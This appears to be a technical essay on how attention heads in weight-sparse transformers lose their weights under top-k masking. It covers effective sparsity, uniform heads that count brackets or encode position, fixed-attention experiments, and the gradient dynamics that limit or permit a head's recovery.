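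Direct sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero, so it misses the useless surviving weights in all of these cases. Effective sparsity is meant to include them. *Connectivity Matters*, by Vysogorets and Kempe, defines a weight as inactive if the network's output doesn't depend on its value for any input. In the paper's example, pruning removes 11 of a network's 21 connections. Five of the remaining ten lead into or out of neurons that have lost their other connections, so only five still affect the output. The direct compression is 2.1 times, but the effective compression is 4.2 times.

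The gap between direct and effective compression can be much larger. Vysogorets and Kempe randomly removed 99% of the weights in LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits. The direct compression was 100 times, but the effective compression was about 1,000 times because roughly nine in ten of the surviving weights did nothing. With SynFlow, a pruning method that scores each weight by the total strength of the paths running through it, both figures were 100 times. An inactive weight lies on no complete path and scores zero, so SynFlow removes it in the next of its 100 rounds and keeps active weights instead.

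This evidence is older and comes from small vision networks, and the gap depends heavily on the setting. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* compared several methods on image classifiers and found that effective and direct sparsity were almost identical at sparsities where pruning after training doesn't reduce accuracy, the highest of which was 96.5%. Vysogorets and Kempe also found that convolutional networks disconnect less easily than fully connected ones, because several weights link each pair of feature maps. The sparsest transformers have a density of 0.001, well into the range where large gaps appeared, and only one weight links each pair of channels. However, their top-k masking selects weights by magnitude during training, unlike random pruning or SynFlow, so the results for those two methods don't predict how many of the transformers' weights are inactive.

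Applying the idea to attention also requires care. Vysogorets and Kempe test whether a weight lies on a path from input to output, but this test overlooks biases. In the four-channel example, the output weight in channel 3 lies on no such path, yet its size affects the output if that channel has a value bias. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* instead sets every surviving weight to one, feeds in an input of all ones and marks any weight with a zero gradient as disconnected. In a transformer without positional information or sinks, identical inputs would give every token the same value. Moving attention between tokens would then not change the output, so the test would mark every query and key weight as disconnected.

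For a single head, the formulas give the answer directly. Leaving aside the activation cut-off, these are the parameters that can still affect what the head writes:

| State of the head | With an ordinary softmax | With a learned sink |
|---|---|---|
| $W_O$ empty | None | None |
| $W_V$ and $b_V$ both zero | None | None |
| $W_V$ empty, $b_V$ nonzero in a channel that $W_O$ reads | That bias and the output weights it meets | The same, plus the sink and any working query-key parameters |
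| $W_V$ and $W_O$ without a common channel, no bias where $W_O$ reads | None | None |

In a model of width 2048 with 16 channels per head, a head with no output weights but average query, key and value slices has about 98 nonzero weights, 33 in each slice, and all of them are useless. Counting these weights gives the head a density of 0.00075, not far below the model's average, but its effective density is zero. If the minimum of four nonzero values applies to the incoming weights of each query, key and value channel, the head has at least 192 useless weights.

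These weights also leave fewer query, key and value weights for the layer's other heads, because top-k masking keeps a fixed number in each matrix. With 128 heads, each of the layer's four matrices keeps about 4,200 weights. If ten heads had no output weights but an average number of query, key and value weights, about 980 of the layer's 16,800 surviving weights, or 6%, would do nothing.

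## Can a head with uniform or fixed attention do useful work?

A head that weights all visible tokens equally can still measure how common something is in the text so far, which a model can use to count brackets or determine the current position in the text. It can't pick out one particular earlier token. In experiments on dense models, fixed attention was good enough for classifying the sentiment of a review but not for looking up a specific item.

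### A head that counts brackets

In the bracket-counting task, a model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues reduced the circuit for this task to three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711, which therefore mark every opening bracket in the text.
2. Head 125 in layer 2 adds these channels together in a single value channel. Its queries are nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it averages that value over the context. It writes the average to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues interpret as list depth.
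3. Head 80 in layer 4 turns channel 1249 into a query. Inside a nested list, the query is large enough for the attention scores to exceed the head's learned sink. The head then writes a positive number to channel 1079, and the model predicts two closing brackets. In a flat list, nearly all the attention goes to the sink, so the head writes almost nothing.

Head 85 in layer 3 runs essentially the same computation as head 125, and another head in that layer copies channel 1249. Gao and colleagues found that zeroing what layer 3 adds to this channel raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a linear function of what layer 2 adds raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 therefore mostly amplifies the count from layer 2, and the amplified signal matters for ordinary code as well as for the task prompts.

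Gao and colleagues describe the queries of head 125 but not its query weights, so it isn't clear whether its query slice is empty or just has little effect. Checking the weights that OpenAI released would settle this.

The average measures the density of opening brackets, not the depth of the list. Gao and colleagues describe a value channel that is active at opening brackets, and they mention no negative signal at closing ones. If there is none, a closed list adds as much to the average as an open one. On short prompts the difference rarely matters, since a nested list has at least two opening brackets and a flat list has one.

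### Two ways to fool the average

If the model relies on an average, extra brackets should push the average up and extra tokens should pull it down. Suppose that each opening bracket has a value of 1 and that the model predicts two closing brackets when the average exceeds 0.075:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (correct) |
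| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (correct) |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 25 | 0.12 | Two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both errors in practice. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. On very long nested lists, the unpruned model failed to predict the second bracket, and its errors closely tracked the activation of channel 1249. They call the second effect context dilution.

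Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they count by averaging too, though they could fail for other reasons.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the long nested list in the table has a lower average than the short flat one. A threshold that falls as the context grows could help, and head 80 may have one, but it falls too slowly. If the head's keys are constant, the score needed to overcome its sink falls with the logarithm of the context length, so it is 1.4 lower at token 80 than at token 20. If the score is 100 times the average and the threshold is 7.5 at token 20, the short nested list passes with a score of 10. At token 80 the threshold is 6.1, and the long nested list fails with a score of 2.5.

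A large sink in head 125 would have prevented most of the dilution. With $\beta = 7$, the weight per token would fall by only 5% between tokens 20 and 80, so the output would be close to a true count. The dilution suggests that the sink receives little of the attention.

### Counting without dilution

Dilution is harmless if later layers need only the sign of the average. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, used this to design a transformer that recognises balanced brackets. They set a head's key matrix to zero, which makes its attention uniform, and give opening brackets a value of +1 and closing brackets a value of −1. After $i$ tokens the head's average is

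$$\frac{\text{opening brackets} - \text{closing brackets}}{i}.$$

A string of brackets is balanced if the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets never falls below zero and is exactly zero at the end. Dividing by $i$ doesn't change either condition. Very long strings can still be hard, because the model has to distinguish an average as small as $1/i$ from zero.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones. In one task, two kinds of brackets can overlap freely, but each kind must balance. A model without positional encodings reached 100% accuracy on strings of 51 to 100 symbols and 93.0% on strings of 101 to 150. A model with absolute positional encodings reached 85.2% and 63.3%. The trained models' internal activations correlated strongly with the hand-designed solution, so training can apparently produce this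 kind of averaging.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) presents the same idea as a two-layer recipe. The first layer computes the running balance and flags every point where it is negative, and a head in the second layer collects the flags. If the model's parameters can't depend on the length of the string, the recipe can't produce an exact 0 or 1, because the necessary comparisons depend on length. A fixed threshold has the same difficulty with long lists.

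When there are several kinds of brackets that must nest properly, a model must also determine which kind to close next. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reviews a hand-written algorithm that divides this work between two heads. The first attends uniformly and computes depth divided by position, which an MLP layer converts into a separate vector for each depth. The second uses these vectors to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Only the second head needs working query-key weights.

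Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that even the second head can be uniform under some conditions. If the first layer supplies the type and depth of every bracket, the values of matching brackets can cancel in the average, leaving only the contribution of brackets that are still open. A large enough MLP can determine from this which kind to close. The proof covers strings of any length, but it assumes a LayerNorm directly on the attention output, which removes the factor $1/i$. Gao and colleagues' models normalise the whole residual stream instead, so their bracket count still fades as the string gets longer.

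Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on this task. Models with at least 97% accuracy had very different attention patterns, and most didn't show the expected focus on the last open bracket. Uniform attention is therefore weak evidence that a head is idle.

### Position from an average

A uniform head can also tell the model where it is in the text. Suppose that one value channel is 1 at the first token, for example because every text begins with a special start token, and 0 everywhere else. The average at token $i$ is then

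$$\frac{1}{i}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{i}.$$

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses this construction to prove that a transformer without positional encodings can recover absolute positions in its first layer. The keys are constant, and an MLP converts $1/i$ into $i$. The query matrix can be anything, so the head would work just as well if pruning removed all its query weights.

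The signal is much more precise early in the text. It changes by 0.009 between tokens 10 and 11 but by only 0.000025 between tokens 200 and 201. The signal also depends on the start token appearing only once. If a context contains several documents, each with its own start token, the head outputs the number of documents so far divided by $i$, and the position becomes ambiguous.

Once the model has computed each token's position, a later head can use it to favour nearby tokens. In the same proof, that head has two query channels with values $1$ and $-i$, and two key channels with values $j$ and $1$. Their dot product is $j - i$, which falls steadily with distance, much like an ALiBi penalty. One uniform head in the first layer could therefore supply the position information that all later heads need to do this.

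Language models without positional encodings do learn positions in practice. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, 2022) trained dense models of 1.3 billion parameters with different position schemes and compared their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Perplexity was 13.10 without positional encodings, slightly worse than the 13.05 with learned position embeddings. Small networks trained to predict a token's position from the hidden state did about as well on the middle layers of the two models. These networks were more accurate near the start of the text, as expected from a signal like $1/i$.

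Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask is responsible, because it lets a model infer how many tokens come before the current one. To test this, they trained models that see the whole text and fill in missing words. These models had a perplexity of 147.18 without positional encodings, compared with about 4 with them.

These results don't show that the models used the exact $1/i$ construction. Position information built up over the first four layers, but the construction needs only one layer. *The Impact of Positional Encoding* also compared attention patterns across trained models and found that models without positional encodings had patterns most similar to T5's, which depend on relative distance.

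Position can also leak out of an average that has no start token to rely on. If the value vectors at different tokens point in independent random directions and have similar lengths, the running means at tokens $s$ and $i$ (with $s < i$) have a cosine similarity of about

$$\sqrt{s/i}.$$

The mean at token 100 is then almost identical to the mean at token 99 (similarity 0.995) but less similar to the mean at token 50 (0.71), because those two share fewer vectors. The mean also gets shorter as the context grows. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) shows that even a randomly initialised, frozen transformer with a causal mask contains position information.

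*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) measures how often a token's vector is more similar to a nearby token's vector than to a distant one's. The rate was about 50% for the token embeddings, as expected by chance. After one attention layer, it was 97% to 99% in untrained models and 80% to 95% in trained ones, depending on the task. The untrained models are more comparable to uniform heads because their small initial weights keep attention scores near zero, which makes attention nearly uniform. In the trained models, similarity between vectors indicated position more reliably than vector length did.

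This information is not enough for some purposes. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that an activation of $1/i$ lets a model do less than absolute position encodings do. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that leaving out positional embeddings made little difference to the loss of their sparse models. The key channels that grow steadily through the context in those models must get position information from somewhere, possibly from a uniform head, but no one has traced them to their source.

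### What averaging loses

A uniform head can't select tokens by content, so the signal from a single important token shrinks as the text gets longer. Value weights that filter out irrelevant tokens can partly compensate, as in the natural-language circuit whose uniform head is activated almost only by names. But if the text contains two names, such a head outputs a blend of both, and the current token can't make it weight one more than the other.

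By itself, the head also can't distinguish the order of earlier tokens. If opening brackets count as +1 and closing brackets as −1, the strings "[ ]" and "] [" both average zero at the second token because they contain the same symbols. Their averages differ at the first token, where the balanced string gives +1 and the other gives −1. The bracket recognisers described above use this difference by checking the running average at every token and passing any error to a second layer.

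Stacking two uniform heads can make order matter even without an MLP layer in between. Suppose that a uniform head in the second layer reads only the running means written by one in the first. An early token is part of more of these means than a late one, so it counts for more in the final result. Token $k$ ends up with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=k}^{i}\frac{1}{j}.$$

At the fourth token, the four tokens have weights of 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. Together the two heads act like a single fixed-pattern head that favours the beginning of the text, and they still can't select tokens by content.

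Adding more uniform heads to the same layer helps less. Without sinks or an activation cut-off, and with all biases zero, every uniform head in a layer averages the same input vectors. If $\bar{x}_i$ is that average, the heads together write

$$\bar{x}_i \sum_h W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)},$$

where $h$ runs over the uniform heads. One uniform head with enough attention channels could do the same job. Heads with different fixed patterns don't merge in this way, because each computes a different average.

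### Fixed attention in dense models

No one has tested how well a weight-sparse model performs when all its heads have fixed attention, but two studies of dense models come close. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) took BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read text in both directions and already had normal attention, and replaced each head's attention weights with their average over many inputs. They kept the rest of the model frozen and trained a small classifier on its activations for each of six language tasks.

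Fixing every head in this way reduced performance by 8% on average relative to the same classifiers on the original models. Fixing only the half of the heads that depended least on the input usually made little difference and sometimes improved the results. Models that originally performed better tended to lose more when all their heads were fixed.

The average conceals large differences between tasks. These are some of the scores for RoBERTa-base, where higher is better:

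| Attention | Finding names | Sentiment | Judging grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Average over inputs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Weights that fade with distance | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| None (heads zeroed) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

For finding names, even a generic pattern that fades with distance was much better than no attention. For the other two tasks, the generic pattern was no better than zeroing the heads, but each head's own average pattern preserved much of the original performance. These averages were rarely uniform, and about 90% mostly favoured the current token or its neighbours. The results are therefore better evidence about fixed-pattern heads than about uniform ones.

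Fixed attention did more damage when Hassid and colleagues tested the models on their pretraining task, filling in missing words. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, so perplexity was about 2.7 to 4.5 times higher. Hassid and colleagues think the models had become too specialised in this task to do it well with altered attention. As evidence, they report that the logarithm rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task.

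The other study, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by training models with restricted attention from the start. It compares a standard transformer with two restricted versions. In Frozen-QK, the query and key weights keep their random initial values. Attention still depends on the text, because these weights multiply representations of the text that the rest of the model learns. In MixiT, a fixed random matrix replaces the attention weights, so each head mixes tokens the same way for any text.

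| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Recognising balanced brackets | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
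| Predicting educational web text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

MixiT matched or beat the standard model on brackets, addition and sentiment but failed at lookup. In the lookup task, the model is given up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and has to produce the matching value. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. MixiT can't form one because the position to copy from changes with the text. Frozen-QK did form induction heads. One head attended to the previous token, and a head in the next layer used the result to retrieve the right value.

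The bracket result needs careful interpretation because all the strings in that task were 40 symbols long. A model trained and tested at a single length can use a fixed threshold without risk of dilution.

Language modelling fell between these extremes. On Wikipedia text, MixiT's perplexity was about 2.6 times that of the standard model, compared with 1.3 times for Frozen-QK. MixiT's attention was fixed throughout training, so its deficit can't be the result of altering a model that had already specialised. Predicting text seems to benefit from input-dependent attention, which makes specialisation a less convincing explanation for the large losses in Hassid and colleagues' models.

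A head that has lost its query-key weights is more like a MixiT head than a Frozen-QK head. Frozen-QK shows that a model can work without *learning* these weights, but the model still uses them to compare tokens. MixiT isn't an exact match either, because each of its heads has a different random pattern. Dong and colleagues found that adding more of these heads improved accuracy on addition and bracket matching, but several uniform heads in one layer would all have the same pattern.

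However, every head in MixiT has fixed attention, whereas a weight-sparse model may have only a few degenerate heads alongside others that can still retrieve information from specific tokens. In the bracket-counting circuit, for example, head 125 only needs to compute an average, because head 80 can turn it into a decision.

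## How could sparse training produce degenerate heads, and can they recover?

Top-k masking fixes how many weights each matrix keeps but not how a layer's heads share them, so a head can lose all its weights in a matrix. Whether it can recover depends on which weights it lost. A head with no query weights can still get a gradient for them, but a head that has lost both its value and output weights usually gets no gradient for any of its weights. Even with a gradient, a zeroed weight returns only if a single update makes it large enough to displace another.

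### One training step

Gao and colleagues use AdamW, a standard optimizer that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient and also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). A training step has three parts:

1. The model predicts a batch of text with its surviving weights, and backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeroed ones. If the root-mean-square of the gradient exceeds 1, they scale it down to 1.
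2. AdamW updates two moving averages for each weight $w$ with gradient $g$, and then the weight itself. Leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps, and writing $\eta$ for the learning rate:

$$\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu + 0.1\,g, \qquad \nu \leftarrow 0.95\,\nu + 0.05\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\nu} + 0.1} + 0.1\,w\Big).$$

3. In each matrix, the mask keeps the $k$ entries of largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. It leaves the moving averages alone.

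Because $k$ is the same fraction of every matrix, no matrix can end up empty. But a layer's $W_Q$ contains the slices of all its heads, and the mask ranks the entries regardless of which head they belong to.

Suppose a small $W_Q$ has two head slices and its budget has just fallen from five nonzero entries to four. Head A has four of the five current weights, the smallest of them 0.31, and head B has one, 0.29. The mask removes head B's only weight, and the matrix still meets its budget exactly.

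The mask ranks weights by size, which is an imperfect guide to usefulness. Leaving aside the activation cut-off, doubling a head's key weights and halving its query weights doesn't change its attention, but makes the query weights more likely to fall below the threshold. A head may also lose its query weights because they contribute little. The bracket-counting head works with queries near zero, so emptying its query slice would do little harm and leave more of the budget for other heads.

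GPT-2's original code stores a layer's query, key and value weights in one matrix. If Gao and colleagues mask a combined matrix like this, the three types of weight also share one limit on nonzero entries, so keeping more of one type leaves fewer for the others.

### Which weights still receive a gradient

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradients for a single head with an ordinary softmax and no biases. Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $o_i$, and let $u_i = \delta_i W_O^{\top}$ be the same gradient carried back through the output weights. The product $r_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ then measures how much the loss would rise if token $i$ paid more attention to token $j$. The gradient for the attention score is

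$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(r_{ij} - \sum_{l \le i} a_{il}\, r_{il}\Big),$$

so training raises the scores of tokens whose values reduce the loss more than the head's current average does. In the row-vector notation used here, the gradients for the four matrices are

$$\nabla W_Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, x_i^{\top} k_j, \qquad \nabla W_K = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, x_j^{\top} q_i,$$

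$$\nabla W_V = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{\top} u_i, \qquad \nabla W_O = \sum_i \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big)^{\top} \delta_i.$$

The first three sums run over all pairs of tokens with $j \le i$. Agarwal and colleagues study a head that feeds directly into the model's predictions. In a deeper model $\delta_i$ comes from the later layers, but the formulas are the same.

Each matrix's gradient depends on its partner: $W_Q$ needs keys, $W_K$ needs queries, $W_V$ needs output weights and $W_O$ needs values. Setting the missing parts to zero shows which weights can still learn:

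| Slices that are empty | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_V$ | $W_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Key only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Query and key | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Output only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Value and output | No | No | No | No |

**Query and key weights.** If only the query slice is empty, attention is uniform and the gradient for $W_Q$ becomes

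$$\nabla W_Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i x_i^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}_i(r, k),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is the covariance over the tokens visible at $i$. A query channel gets a signal when its key channel tends to be larger, or smaller, at tokens whose values would help. If the keys are constant, the covariance is zero and $W_Q$ gets no signal.

Experiments on dense models confirm that a head can start with all its query weights at zero and learn nonzero ones. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) discusses this initialization as an option in *μP*, a set of rules for choosing initial weights and learning rates. Lingle (2024) tested it in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, using 24-layer transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters outside the embeddings. The models trained normally and reached a slightly but consistently lower loss than with random initial query weights.

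When a head's query and key slices are both empty, neither can recover by gradient descent, because each slice's gradient contains the other slice as a factor. This happens because the comparison is split into two matrices. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyses a model with a single combined query-key matrix and shows that its gradient is informative even when the matrix is zero. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), which deliberately starts training with attention that ignores the input, sets only one of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero or makes both small.

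A head stuck in this way can still train its value and output weights, so it can learn what to average and where to write the result, but its attention stays uniform.

**Value and output weights.** If a head's value or output weights are all zero, its query and key weights stop learning too, because the score gradient $G_{ij}$ contains $r_{ij}$, which is then zero. The head can still recover if the other of these two slices is still nonzero. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) found that, in several dense architectures, starting the output projections at zero gave a lower loss than starting them at small random values. After the first update, the output weights are no longer zero and the rest of the head begins to learn.

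A surviving value bias changes some of these results. If $W_V$ is empty but $b_V$ is not, $W_O$ still gets a gradient in the channels with a bias. This is true even if $W_O$ is empty too, so the head in the last row of the table could begin to recover. With an ordinary softmax the scores still get nothing, because all tokens have the same value. With a learned sink, it does matter how much attention the tokens receive in total. If $A_i$ is that total, the score gradient is

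$$G_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(1 - A_i)\; u_i \cdot b_V,$$

and the query and key weights can learn when to switch the constant on. A sink similarly lets $W_Q$ learn when the keys are constant but nonzero.

The same rules apply to each attention channel separately. A query channel's gradient depends only on the matching key channel, and vice versa, so a channel that is empty in both the query and the key gets no gradient and stays empty, even if the rest of the head works. A head can therefore lose its channels one at a time and never regain them.

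The activation cut-off keeps only the largest quarter of a layer's queries, keys and values, which could prevent recovery even in the recoverable cases. A top-k function normally passes gradients back only to the entries it kept, and it would rarely keep a query of exactly zero. Such a query would get a gradient only at tokens where fewer than a quarter of the layer's queries were nonzero, so that some zeros were kept too. Gao and colleagues don't describe how they handle this in backpropagation. If they use the standard method, an empty query, key or value slice may get little or no gradient even when its partner is intact.

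### Weights without a gradient shrink

Weight decay keeps shrinking a weight even when its gradient is zero. With the decay of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues use, such a weight halves in about $6.9/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or 6,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. As it shrinks, other weights in the matrix become larger than it, and the mask eventually removes it.

Losing one slice can therefore cause a head to lose the others. If a head's output slice is empty, its query, key and value weights all shrink. The output weights can recover only while some values are nonzero, so this has to happen before the value weights disappear. Once the output and value weights are both gone, the head cannot recover unless it has a value bias.

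Small gradients can start the same decline. If a head's output weights are small, the gradients for its query, key and value weights are small too. Adam usually compensates by dividing each gradient by its recent size. But Gao and colleagues add 0.1 to the denominator instead of the typical $10^{-8}$ or so. For gradients well below 0.1, this makes the updates roughly proportional to the gradient, so a head that contributes little also learns slowly.

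Weight decay may also cause the two sides of a channel to disappear together. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) study matrices that a model uses only as a product, such as $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ or $W_V W_O$. They prove that at any stationary point of a loss with an L2 penalty (a penalty on squared weights, closely related to weight decay), both sides of each channel have the same sum of squared weights. Scaling up a channel's query weights and scaling down its key weights by the same factor leaves the product unchanged, but the penalty is smallest when the two sides are equal in size. This argument also works under a fixed mask, since scaling doesn't change which weights are zero, though the activation cut-off makes it only approximate.

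Kobayashi and colleagues found that the query and key sides of most channels they examined in the dense model Llama 2 were close in size. If this carries over to weight-sparse models, a weak channel's query and key weights would tend to approach their cut-offs at about the same time, making the head more likely to end up in the state where neither side can recover.

Weight decay alone probably isn't strong enough to empty whole channels. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear model, weight decay eliminates every component of the product weaker than a threshold. They also found that a decay of 0.1 noticeably reduced the rank of the attention products (roughly the number of independent comparisons a head can make) in 125-million-parameter language models. However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that in a more modern setup the products were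 still close to full rank at 0.1, and that a decay of 1.0 reduced the rank of the query-key product by about half. In sparse training, decay only needs to push a weight below the mask's cut-off, which takes much less decay than shrinking it to zero.

### The jump back from zero

An ordinary weight can grow from zero through many small updates. A masked weight can't, because the mask resets it after every step. To return, it has to exceed the cut-off $\tau$, the size of the smallest weight that the matrix keeps, in a single update:

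$$\eta\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sqrt{\nu} + 0.1} > \tau.$$

If the cut-off is 0.05 and the gradient would move the weight by 0.002 per step, an unmasked weight would reach the cut-off from zero in 25 steps, but a masked weight would never reach it.

Gao and colleagues keep the moving averages for masked weights too, but this doesn't solve the problem. $\mu$ averages recent gradients instead of summing them, so a steady gradient can't make it larger than the gradient itself. For the settings in the formula, $|\mu|$ is never more than about 1.2 times $\sqrt{\nu}$. A masked weight can therefore return only if the cut-off is below about 1.2 times the learning rate, or below 0.09 times the learning rate with a steady gradient of 0.01.

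A higher learning rate makes it easier for masked weights to return. Gao and colleagues multiply an ordinary learning rate schedule, which rises briefly and then declines, by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. This factor is about 32 times larger at a density of 0.001 than in a dense model. They introduced it because sparser models needed higher learning rates, and found that gradual sparsification brought no benefit without it. Once the density stops falling, the learning rate only declines, so fewer masked weights should be able to return late in training.

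Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't explore different masks as efficiently as it could. They contrast it with an earlier method by Jayakumar and colleagues (2021), which stores the values of weights outside the top k instead of setting them to zero. If training also updates the stored values, a head could gradually rebuild a slice while the mask still excludes it.

### Safeguards and their side effects

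Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and reduce the density linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. This gives heads time to develop functions before the competition becomes severe. But most of the relative reduction happens near the end of the linear schedule. With a target density of 0.001 and a width of 2048, the average head slice drops from about 3,300 of its 32,768 weights at 45% of training to 33 at the halfway point. A head that loses its last weights during this period has had little time to adapt.

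The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* instead used an exponential schedule, which removes the same proportion of the remaining weights in each interval and slightly improved the loss. With the same target, the average slice would already have only about 65 weights at the 45% mark. It isn't clear how much the schedule matters for heads. Gao and colleagues say that lengthy annealing (gradual weight reduction) helps optimization substantially, but that some schedules with a rapid early drop reached a similar final loss.

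Because of a bug, the biases and the embedding and unembedding matrices went from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Gao and colleagues kept the bug because fixing it made the models very slightly worse. Heads that relied on a value bias to keep learning may have lost that bias then.

The most direct protection is a minimum of four nonzero values per neuron or attention channel, which Gao and colleagues introduced to reduce the number of dead neurons. They found that it hurts the loss, and they aren't sure they would use it again. They also say it may artificially preserve irrelevant neurons that would otherwise die. The same could be true of attention channels. Four tiny weights keep a slice from being empty and allow some gradient to reach its partner, but they don't make the head useful.

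The minimum may also be impossible to satisfy at the highest sparsity. If it applies to the incoming weights of every query channel in a model of width 2048, $W_Q$ needs at least $4 \times 2048 = 8{,}192$ nonzero entries. A density of 0.001 allows only about 4,200, so meeting the minimum would take a density of about 0.002. Gao and colleagues describe the rule as something they try to respect and don't explain what happens when it can't be met, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a model of this size will have no empty slices.

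Even with the minimum, Gao and colleagues report that their procedure leaves many dead neurons, though they give no number and don't mention heads. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a figure for a different kind of sparsity, in which a penalty reduces how many neurons are active but leaves the weights dense. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of the neurons in the feed-forward (MLP) layers were inactive for entire training steps of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties raised this share. Because those neurons had dense weights, the figure is weak evidence of how many neurons or heads top-k masking would disable.

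In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced top-k masking with a method by Louizos and colleagues (2018), which adds a smooth approximation of the number of nonzero weights to the loss as a penalty. Under strong penalties, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. Gao and colleagues prevented this by clipping the penalty at a fixed minimum, so that switching off more weights no longer lowered it. The method still had a slightly higher loss than top-k masking at every sparsity level on a toy language task. Top-k masking can't switch off the whole model, because it always keeps $k$ weights in each matrix, but it can still switch off all the weights of a single head, which then stops learning.

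The second experiment used a faster, approximate top-k that selects weights from separate buckets. The buckets happened to line up with the rows of the matrix, and the structure this imposed on the weights made training worse. If each row had its own quota, and the rows corresponded to attention channels, no head could have lost its whole slice. Equal quotas might then prevent empty slices but raise the loss. But Gao and colleagues don't specify what the rows represented or how much the quotas contributed to the worse training.

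### Reviving a head by reinitialising it

If gradients can't restore a head, the remaining option is to give it new weights. The most direct evidence that this can work comes from dense models. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) examined four BLOOM language models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In 31% to 44% of their heads, most of the attention went to the first token. These heads had collapsed during ordinary training, not because of sparsity, and their weights were intact.

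Schallon repaired the 1.7-billion-parameter model in two rounds. For each collapsed head, Schallon reset the query, key and value weights to random values, set the output weights to zero so that the head wouldn't disrupt later layers, and trained only these weights. The number of heads that Schallon classifies as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the collapsed heads without first resetting their weights restored none of them in 15 passes over the data.

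The score gradient partly explains why. It contains the factor $a_{ij}$, so when the first token takes 95% of the attention, the other tokens get only about a twentieth of the signal they would get under uniform attention. Most of the collapsed heads were less extreme than this, so there may be other reasons too. Schallon attributes this to steep ALiBi distance penalties, but the paper's list of slopes shows the affected heads have the gentlest ones. A uniform head doesn't have this problem, and its attention can respond readily to changes in the scores, provided its query and key weights can change at all.

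It is less clear that the repaired heads do anything useful. Schallon counts a head as healthy mainly if no more than half its attention goes to the first token. A head with new random weights would probably pass this test before any training. Perplexity, where lower is better, gives a mixed picture:

| Model | Schallon's 12 test prompts | Held-out web text (C4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.45 | 32.42 |
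| Repaired, trained on a curated collection | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired, trained on C4 | 29.59 | 29.30 |

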